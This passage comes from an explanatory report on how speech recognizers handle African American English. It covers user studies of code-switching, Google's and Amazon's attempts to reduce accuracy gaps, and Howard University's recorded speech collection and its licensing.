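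Twenty-eight of the 30 participants (93%) said they had changed how they spoke so that a device would understand them. One man said he spoke very clearly and avoided the slang he normally used. Errors left 77% frustrated and about half angry. One participant described the technology as "made for the standard middle-aged white American, which I am not".

These percentages do not describe Black users in general. The researchers screened 1,865 people and chose participants who had experienced errors and already believed that the way they spoke was the cause. As this selection would suggest, nearly all of them had tried speaking differently. Even in this group, opinions varied on whether race was the reason. Of the 28 people who answered, 54% agreed that they had to change their speech because the technology didn't understand people from their racial group, while 32% disagreed.

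The study by Mengesha and colleagues had no white participants, so it can't show whether Black users change their speech more often than white users do. The researchers acknowledge that some problems, such as calling the wrong contact, might be equally common for everyone. The participants' diaries are better evidence of how errors affect people who encounter them regularly. For example, some participants gave up on dictation because correcting the text took as long as typing it.

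### Users in four places

*This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026), a larger study, has since found similar reactions in interviews and online questionnaires from 215 people who said they spoke an underrepresented dialect and regularly used voice technology. The research team recruited them between 2023 and 2025 in Atlanta, Miami Beach and Tucson, and on the Gulf Coast. Many were not Black, and most of the Tucson group were Native American. The 86 people in Atlanta, who were mainly Black, are the most relevant to AAE.

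| Response | Atlanta | All four places |
|---|---|---|
| Felt excluded by culture, ethnicity or race | 44.2% | 53.5% |
| Repeat themselves when a system fails | 87.2% | 82.8% |
| Change how they speak or code-switch | 58.1% | Not asked elsewhere in this form |
| Stop using the technology | 47.7% | 49.8% |

Some participants blamed themselves even when they knew the technology was at fault. One person in Atlanta said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language". A Gulf Coast participant described putting on a "white voice" to get a quick response from Siri.

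Liang and Wassink interpret "stop using the technology" as giving it up completely, which is hard to reconcile with a sample of regular users. The question asked what people did when a system failed, so some probably meant they gave up on one task or device. The list also recorded whether people used each strategy but not how often, so someone who repeats a command once a month counts the same as someone who does so daily.

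The participants were volunteers, recruited partly at community centers and a conference of Black engineers, so the percentages can't be taken as estimates for any city. Like the diary study, this study had no comparison group of mainstream speakers, who also repeat themselves when a device fails. The accounts of switching dialect are more specific to speakers of African American English. Ezema and colleagues cite similar findings from *It's Kind of Like Code-Switching* (Harrington, Garg and colleagues, 2022), in which older Black participants had to adapt their speech when they asked Google Home about health.

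### How changed speech hides the gap

When users adapt their speech to a recognizer, its developer can underestimate how badly it handles their normal speech. Suppose a system gets 10% of words wrong for mainstream speakers. For a group of AAE speakers, it gets 30% wrong when they talk naturally and 12% wrong when they switch toward mainstream English. If they switch for four commands out of five, their average error rate in the company's records will be about 16%. The gap between the two groups will appear to be 6 points, although it is 20 points for natural speech.

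Other measures of use can be just as misleading. A company that counts completed tasks will record a success when someone gets a song to play on the third attempt. If people with the highest error rates stop using the product, new usage data no longer includes them, and average accuracy improves without any change to the software.

In *A partnership with Howard University to improve speech technology for Black voices* (2023), Courtney Heldreth, a Google researcher who also worked on the diary study, writes that Black users shift away from AAE to make voice products understand them, so Google's product data "rarely contains organic speech". A recognizer trained on that data will have few examples of the speech it handles worst, so users will still have a reason to switch. Google and Howard University collected 600 hours of speech outside the products to get recordings of natural AAE.

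People who record commands for a voice assistant, as Meta's paid volunteers did for Fair-Speech, may adjust their speech as they normally do with such devices. If so, tests based on these recordings understate the racial gap in accuracy for natural speech.

### Hiring, courts and medical notes

Many of the most serious harms that researchers and journalists discuss are still predictions. Cunningham and colleagues reviewed 44 papers on speech recognition and AAE or similar varieties, and classified 31 as technical and only 11 as research on how people interact with the systems. A technical test can show that a transcript is wrong, but not whether the error caused anyone to lose a job or receive worse care.

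Hiring is an exception because researchers have tested the effect on interview scores. Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) reports Koenecke's concern about HireVue, whose software transcribes and scores job applicants' recorded answers. HireVue replied that it evaluates candidates only on job-related skills. Neither statement shows whether transcription errors lower Black applicants' scores.

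Hickman, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection*, tested whether speech recognition errors bias interview scores. They transcribed two sets of mock video interviews, one of 1,014 people and one of 414, by hand and with four recognizers, then trained models to score the answers. Commercial recognizers were significantly biased in nearly all comparisons by race, gender and whether English was a second language, but these errors did not lead to meaningful bias in the interview scores.

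Differences between the two systems may explain why the interview results seem to conflict with the tutoring study. A score based on a long answer can stay much the same despite many wrong words, whereas the tutoring classifier had to label utterances lasting a few seconds. Hickman and colleagues also trained their scoring models on the same kinds of transcripts they later scored, so the models could adjust to typical errors. The main tutoring classifier was trained on human transcripts but applied to Whisper's. Neither study tested these explanations. The interview results are reassuring about that study's scoring methods, but they do not show that a commercial product, or an employer who reads or searches the transcripts, would treat applicants equally.

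When Stanford University (2020) announced the five-company study, it warned of serious consequences for courts. The share of unusable transcripts in that study makes this a reasonable concern, but those transcripts came from interviews and no one had corrected them. A direct test would give readers human and machine transcripts of the same testimony and compare their judgments of the witness. It would need to include court reporters, because they may also make errors on AAE.

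Doctors and nurses increasingly use software that drafts medical notes from conversations. *Beyond Time Saved*, a commentary on such tools in nursing, criticizes studies that mention racial differences as a caveat without measuring them. Axios reports that some hospitals have people check the drafts. A nurse who was present for the conversation may notice a missing symptom. Comparing the errors that remain in Black and white patients' final notes would show how well those checks work.

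## Training on more African American speech

Researchers who find a race gap usually recommend training on more AAE, but attempts have had mixed results. Fine-tuning Whisper on tutors' speech narrowed the gap between Black and white tutors, but fine-tuning it on CORAAL made it far worse at transcribing a documentary about Princeville. Both experiments used small collections of speech. Companies have vastly more from their customers, but they usually don't know which customers speak AAE.

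Google's researchers trained software to pick out likely AAE from voice searches, and Google later paid for Howard University to collect new recordings. Amazon's researchers grouped customers by where they lived or by how their voices sounded.

### Picking AAE out of voice searches

Google's recognizer transcribed short spoken queries, which are very different from CORAAL's long interviews. The researchers therefore used CORAAL to find AAE queries instead of training the recognizer on it directly. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* describes five steps:

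1. They trained a classifier to give audio a score near 1 for AAE and near 0 for other English. The AAE examples were about 20 hours of CORAAL interviews from three communities and 23 hours of YouTube. The other examples were 18 hours of mainstream speech from YouTube and US recordings from Common Voice, Mozilla's public collection of volunteers' speech.
2. They gathered anonymized queries from parts of the South where AAE is common and from the 70 largest metropolitan areas.
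3. They kept the queries that scored at least 0.7. This gave them 2.8 million from the South and 5.6 million from the metropolitan areas, about 1.8% of Google's untranscribed queries.
4. A larger recognizer, the "teacher", transcribed these queries automatically.
5. They fine-tuned the smaller recognizer on the teacher's transcripts.

The teacher model could process a whole query before transcribing any of it, while the smaller recognizer had to transcribe as the person spoke. The teacher was therefore probably more accurate, but the smaller recognizer would also learn the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher transcribes "he a pastor" as "he's a pastor", extra AAE recordings will train the smaller recognizer to add the verb.

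The classifier's accuracy is uncertain. On 100 queries with human dialect labels, it found 94.7% of the AAE queries, and 89% of the queries it selected were AAE. But on the 200 queries used to choose the cutoff, it found only 37% of the AAE queries, and the paper does not explain the difference. If the lower figure is more accurate, the method missed most AAE queries.

The study also gives rare direct evidence about a company's training data. Only 5% of the recognizer's original human-transcribed queries came from southern states, and the classifier labeled 2% of those as AAE, so southern AAE would have made up about 0.1% of the data. The true share could be higher, because the classifier may have missed some, but the figures support the suspicion that at least one Google recognizer was trained on very little AAE.

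### How far Google's gap fell

The researchers had people transcribe the test queries, and used the classifier's scores to label each query as AAE or mainstream:

| Test | Recognizer | AAE | Mainstream | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | Original | 6.5% | 5.2% | 1.3 | 1.25 |
| Main test | Fine-tuned | 6.0% | 5.2% | 0.8 | 1.15 |
| 70 metropolitan areas | Original | 6.6% | 4.3% | 2.3 | 1.53 |
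| 70 metropolitan areas | Fine-tuned | 6.4% | 4.4% | 2.0 | 1.45 |
| Same short phrases | Original | 2.1% | 1.2% | 0.9 | 1.75 |
| Same short phrases | Fine-tuned | 1.8% | 1.3% | 0.5 | 1.38 |

The paper's abstract reports a 38.5% reduction in the disparity. That figure comes from the main test, where the AAE error rate went from 25% above the mainstream rate to 15.4% above it. For an AAE speaker, that is one fewer error in every 200 words. In the metropolitan test, the disparity fell by only 15%, or one fewer error in every 500 words. The metropolitan test is arguably fairer because both sets of queries came from the same cities, while in the main test the AAE queries came from the South and the mainstream ones from other regions.

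Accuracy for mainstream speakers stayed the same in the main test and fell very slightly in the metropolitan test. To get this result, the researchers had to lower the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each training step. With a higher rate, the mainstream error rate rose to 5.3% and the AAE error rate fell only to 6.2%.

An earlier experiment shows how much fine-tuning only on AAE can raise error rates for other speakers. For *Cross-Language Transfer Learning, Continuous Learning, and Domain Adaptation* (2020), researchers fine-tuned a recognizer on CORAAL and then tested it on people reading from *The Wall Street Journal*. The error rates were 26% and 21% on two sets of these readings. Mixing *Journal* readings into the fine-tuning data lowered those rates to 8% and 6% and barely raised the error rate for the AAE speakers in CORAAL, from 25.1% to 25.9%.

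Google's researchers also tried fine-tuning on the Southern queries alone. This gave the smallest disparity, 10.9%, but partly because the mainstream error rate rose to 5.5%. The AAE error rate was 6.1%, so this version made more errors on both groups than the one trained on all the queries, and a developer who looked only at the disparity would have chosen the worse recognizer. Fine-tuning on almost twice as many metropolitan queries lowered the AAE error rate only to 6.3%, so the choice of recordings mattered as well as the amount.

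The same classifier chose both the training and the test queries, which is the study's main weakness. AAE speakers whom it missed were absent from both, so the results don't show whether recognition improved for them. The paper recommends testing on speech selected another way. It gives no margins of error, which matter when the improvements are a few tenths of a point.

### Amazon's groups of similar voices

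In 2022, Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, in *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition*, described a way to find poorly served users of Amazon's voice assistant without demographic labels:

1. A program converted each person's recordings of the wake word, which activates the assistant, into numbers describing the voice.
2. The researchers combined the numbers from each person's recordings and sorted people into 50 clusters of similar voices.
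3. They ranked the clusters by the recognizer's average confidence, its own estimate of the probability that a transcript was correct.
4. They labeled the lowest 10% of clusters as poorly served.

The word error rate for these clusters was about 65% higher than for everyone else. The researchers did not analyze who was in the clusters, so this difference does not measure a racial gap. The clusters could include AAE speakers, people with foreign accents, or people whose voices sounded alike because of a poor microphone. The method could also miss some AAE speakers, since a recognizer can assign high confidence to a wrong transcription.

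Amazon's researchers tested remedies only on a different group, defined by location. They looked for ZIP codes where at least 75% of residents belonged to one census category and chose the category with the largest shortfall in confidence. The paper does not name the category, so it is unclear whether the group was mostly Black. The group supplied 0.8% of the training data.

One remedy was to raise that share to 9%, using machine transcripts as Google did. Another was to give the recognizer an extra input stating whether the speaker belonged to the group:

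| Training | Group's error rate above everyone else's | Change in the group's errors | Change in everyone else's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3% | | |
| More speech from the group | 46.2% | 5% fewer | 1.6% more |
| Extra input | 38.5% | 10% fewer | 1.6% more |
| Both | 40.0% | 9% fewer | 1.6% more |

These figures are relative because Amazon did not publish the actual error rates. If everyone else's error rate had been 5%, the group's would have been 7.8%, and the extra input would have lowered it to about 7.0%.

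The two remedies did not work better together, although Dheram and colleagues had expected them to. To find out why, the team trained a classifier to recognize the group by sound. It assigned only 40% of the added recordings to the group, so most of the extra speech may not have had the characteristics the team was trying to add. Location alone is evidently a crude way to find a dialect, which supports Google's decision to combine it with a classifier.

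More recordings also help less if people transcribe them badly. Three Amazon transcribers each produced a different transcript for 26% of the recordings from these ZIP codes, compared with 17% elsewhere. Dheram and colleagues suggest that transcribers, like the recognizer, may have had little exposure to the group's speech.

### The 600 hours from Howard University

Heldreth wrote in September 2023 that Google had begun using dialect classifiers to find AAE in its product data, but that the data was still "insufficient to address the challenge" because code-switching left too little AAE to find. Google therefore funded Project Elevate Black Voices, in which Howard, a historically Black university in Washington, DC, collected AAE speech outside Google's products.

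The researchers held events in several cities, where Black panelists discussed culture, technology and AI. They then invited people to record themselves over three weeks. More than 530 African Americans took part, according to Washingtonian's *How Howard University Is Helping Tech Understand Black Speech* (2025). Participants answered questions such as "What are your hobbies?" and received up to $599 each. A Black-owned company transcribed the recordings, which may help with the kind of disagreement Amazon found.

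The resulting collection has 600 hours of speech from 32 states, nearly four times as much as CORAAL. Howard University released it in June 2025 as the Howard African American English Dataset 1.0. Howard owns the recordings and controls their licensing. Google can use them in its products. At first, access for outside researchers is limited to those at historically Black colleges and universities, who must apply for a specific project, according to Washingtonian. Howard said it would consider wider access later and give priority to work consistent with the project's values.

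The recordings should contain more natural AAE than voice searches do, but they still differ from overheard conversation. Howard linguist David Green said in Heldreth's article that people don't always want to share AAE, and that the team was helping participants bring out regional dialects. Participants who know a project is about AAE may use more of its features than usual, or they may use fewer because they are being recorded.

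Neither Howard nor Google appears to have published error rates for a recognizer trained on the collection. Howard University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence lists a paper, *Centering Black Voices*, on lessons from collecting the speech. Akomoize and colleagues' preliminary report on existing systems, which probably uses some of the same recordings, gives no figures. In October 2026, Hill still described the improvement as work in progress (*Howard University And Google Are Teaching AI To Understand Black Voices*).

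A useful experiment would fine-tune the same recognizer with and without these recordings, then test both versions on new AAE speakers and on speakers of mainstream English. Google could do this without releasing anyone's voice. Heldreth writes that Google's research found that Black people often had a worse experience with speech recognition, but gives no numbers. The closest public figures are the classifier study's error rates, but software assigned the dialect labels, and the paper does not say whether the recognizer was used in a product. Google does not appear to have published error rates by speakers' race for its current products.

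### Differences among AAE speakers

A recognizer trained on AAE from a few places may not work well for AAE speakers elsewhere. Google's classifier was trained partly on CORAAL interviews from three communities, so it may have favored queries that sounded like those speakers. The full CORAAL collection is much more varied, with speakers born between 1888 and 2005, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026). But recordings of the oldest speakers may do little to improve recognition of teenagers' voice searches.

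A large collection of recordings can contain much less relaxed AAE than its total hours suggest, because speakers may shift toward mainstream English in some settings. To find the interviews where this shift was least likely, the researchers in that 2026 study kept only those with an African American interviewer who was close to the speaker. Just 48 interviews, from four places, qualified.

Cunningham and colleagues argue that recognizers need continual updating because AAE keeps changing. Without updates, they argue, some AAE speakers could benefit while others fall behind. Howard's coverage of 32 states partly addresses regional variation, and its researchers also hope to add other dialects of the African diaspora spoken in the United States. Reporting error rates by region and age, instead of one average for AAE, would show which speakers still need better recognition.

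### Inferring race from a voice

Software that detects AAE comes close to inferring a speaker's race. It would mislabel many people because race and dialect don't always match, but a company could still misuse the results, for example to choose which advertisements someone sees. Google's researchers used anonymized queries and only coarse locations. Heldreth calls the company's privacy rules a "self-imposed, positive constraint" on collecting AAE.

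Google used its classifier to choose training data, so the finished recognizer does not need to label anyone. Amazon's extra input requires the system to assign each user to a group whenever it transcribes their speech. In Amazon's test, that input worked better than adding training data, so there may be a trade-off between accuracy and privacy.

Grouping people by voice avoids racial labels, but if one of Amazon's clusters consisted mostly of Black customers, membership in it would reveal much the same information as a label. Without labels, Amazon would also find it harder to check whether its remedies had helped Black customers.

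### Ownership of the recordings

The people whose voice searches Google selected did not sign up for a project on AAE, and the classifier paper does not discuss their consent. Howard's participants volunteered, were paid and could ask about privacy at the events. Cunningham and colleagues cite Howard's project as an example of historically Black institutions keeping control of data. Few of the studies they reviewed gave communities a say in how developers collected speech or built systems, and none of the technical papers included a community-led audit.

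Howard's control of the recordings has drawbacks for AAE speakers as well as benefits. Amazon, Apple and Microsoft cannot train on the recordings under the initial terms, so their customers don't benefit directly. CORAAL's license forbids commercial use, which leaves those companies to collect their own AAE recordings or negotiate with Howard. Researchers outside historically Black institutions also can't use Howard's recordings to check any improvement that Google reports.

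Opening the collection to everyone would solve those problems but make misuse harder to prevent. A voice can identify a speaker even without a name, and nobody can reliably get recordings back once others have copied them. Howard could instead keep some speakers' recordings out of all training, including Google's, and test companies' systems on them itself. Companies would learn their systems' error rates for AAE speakers without receiving the recordings.
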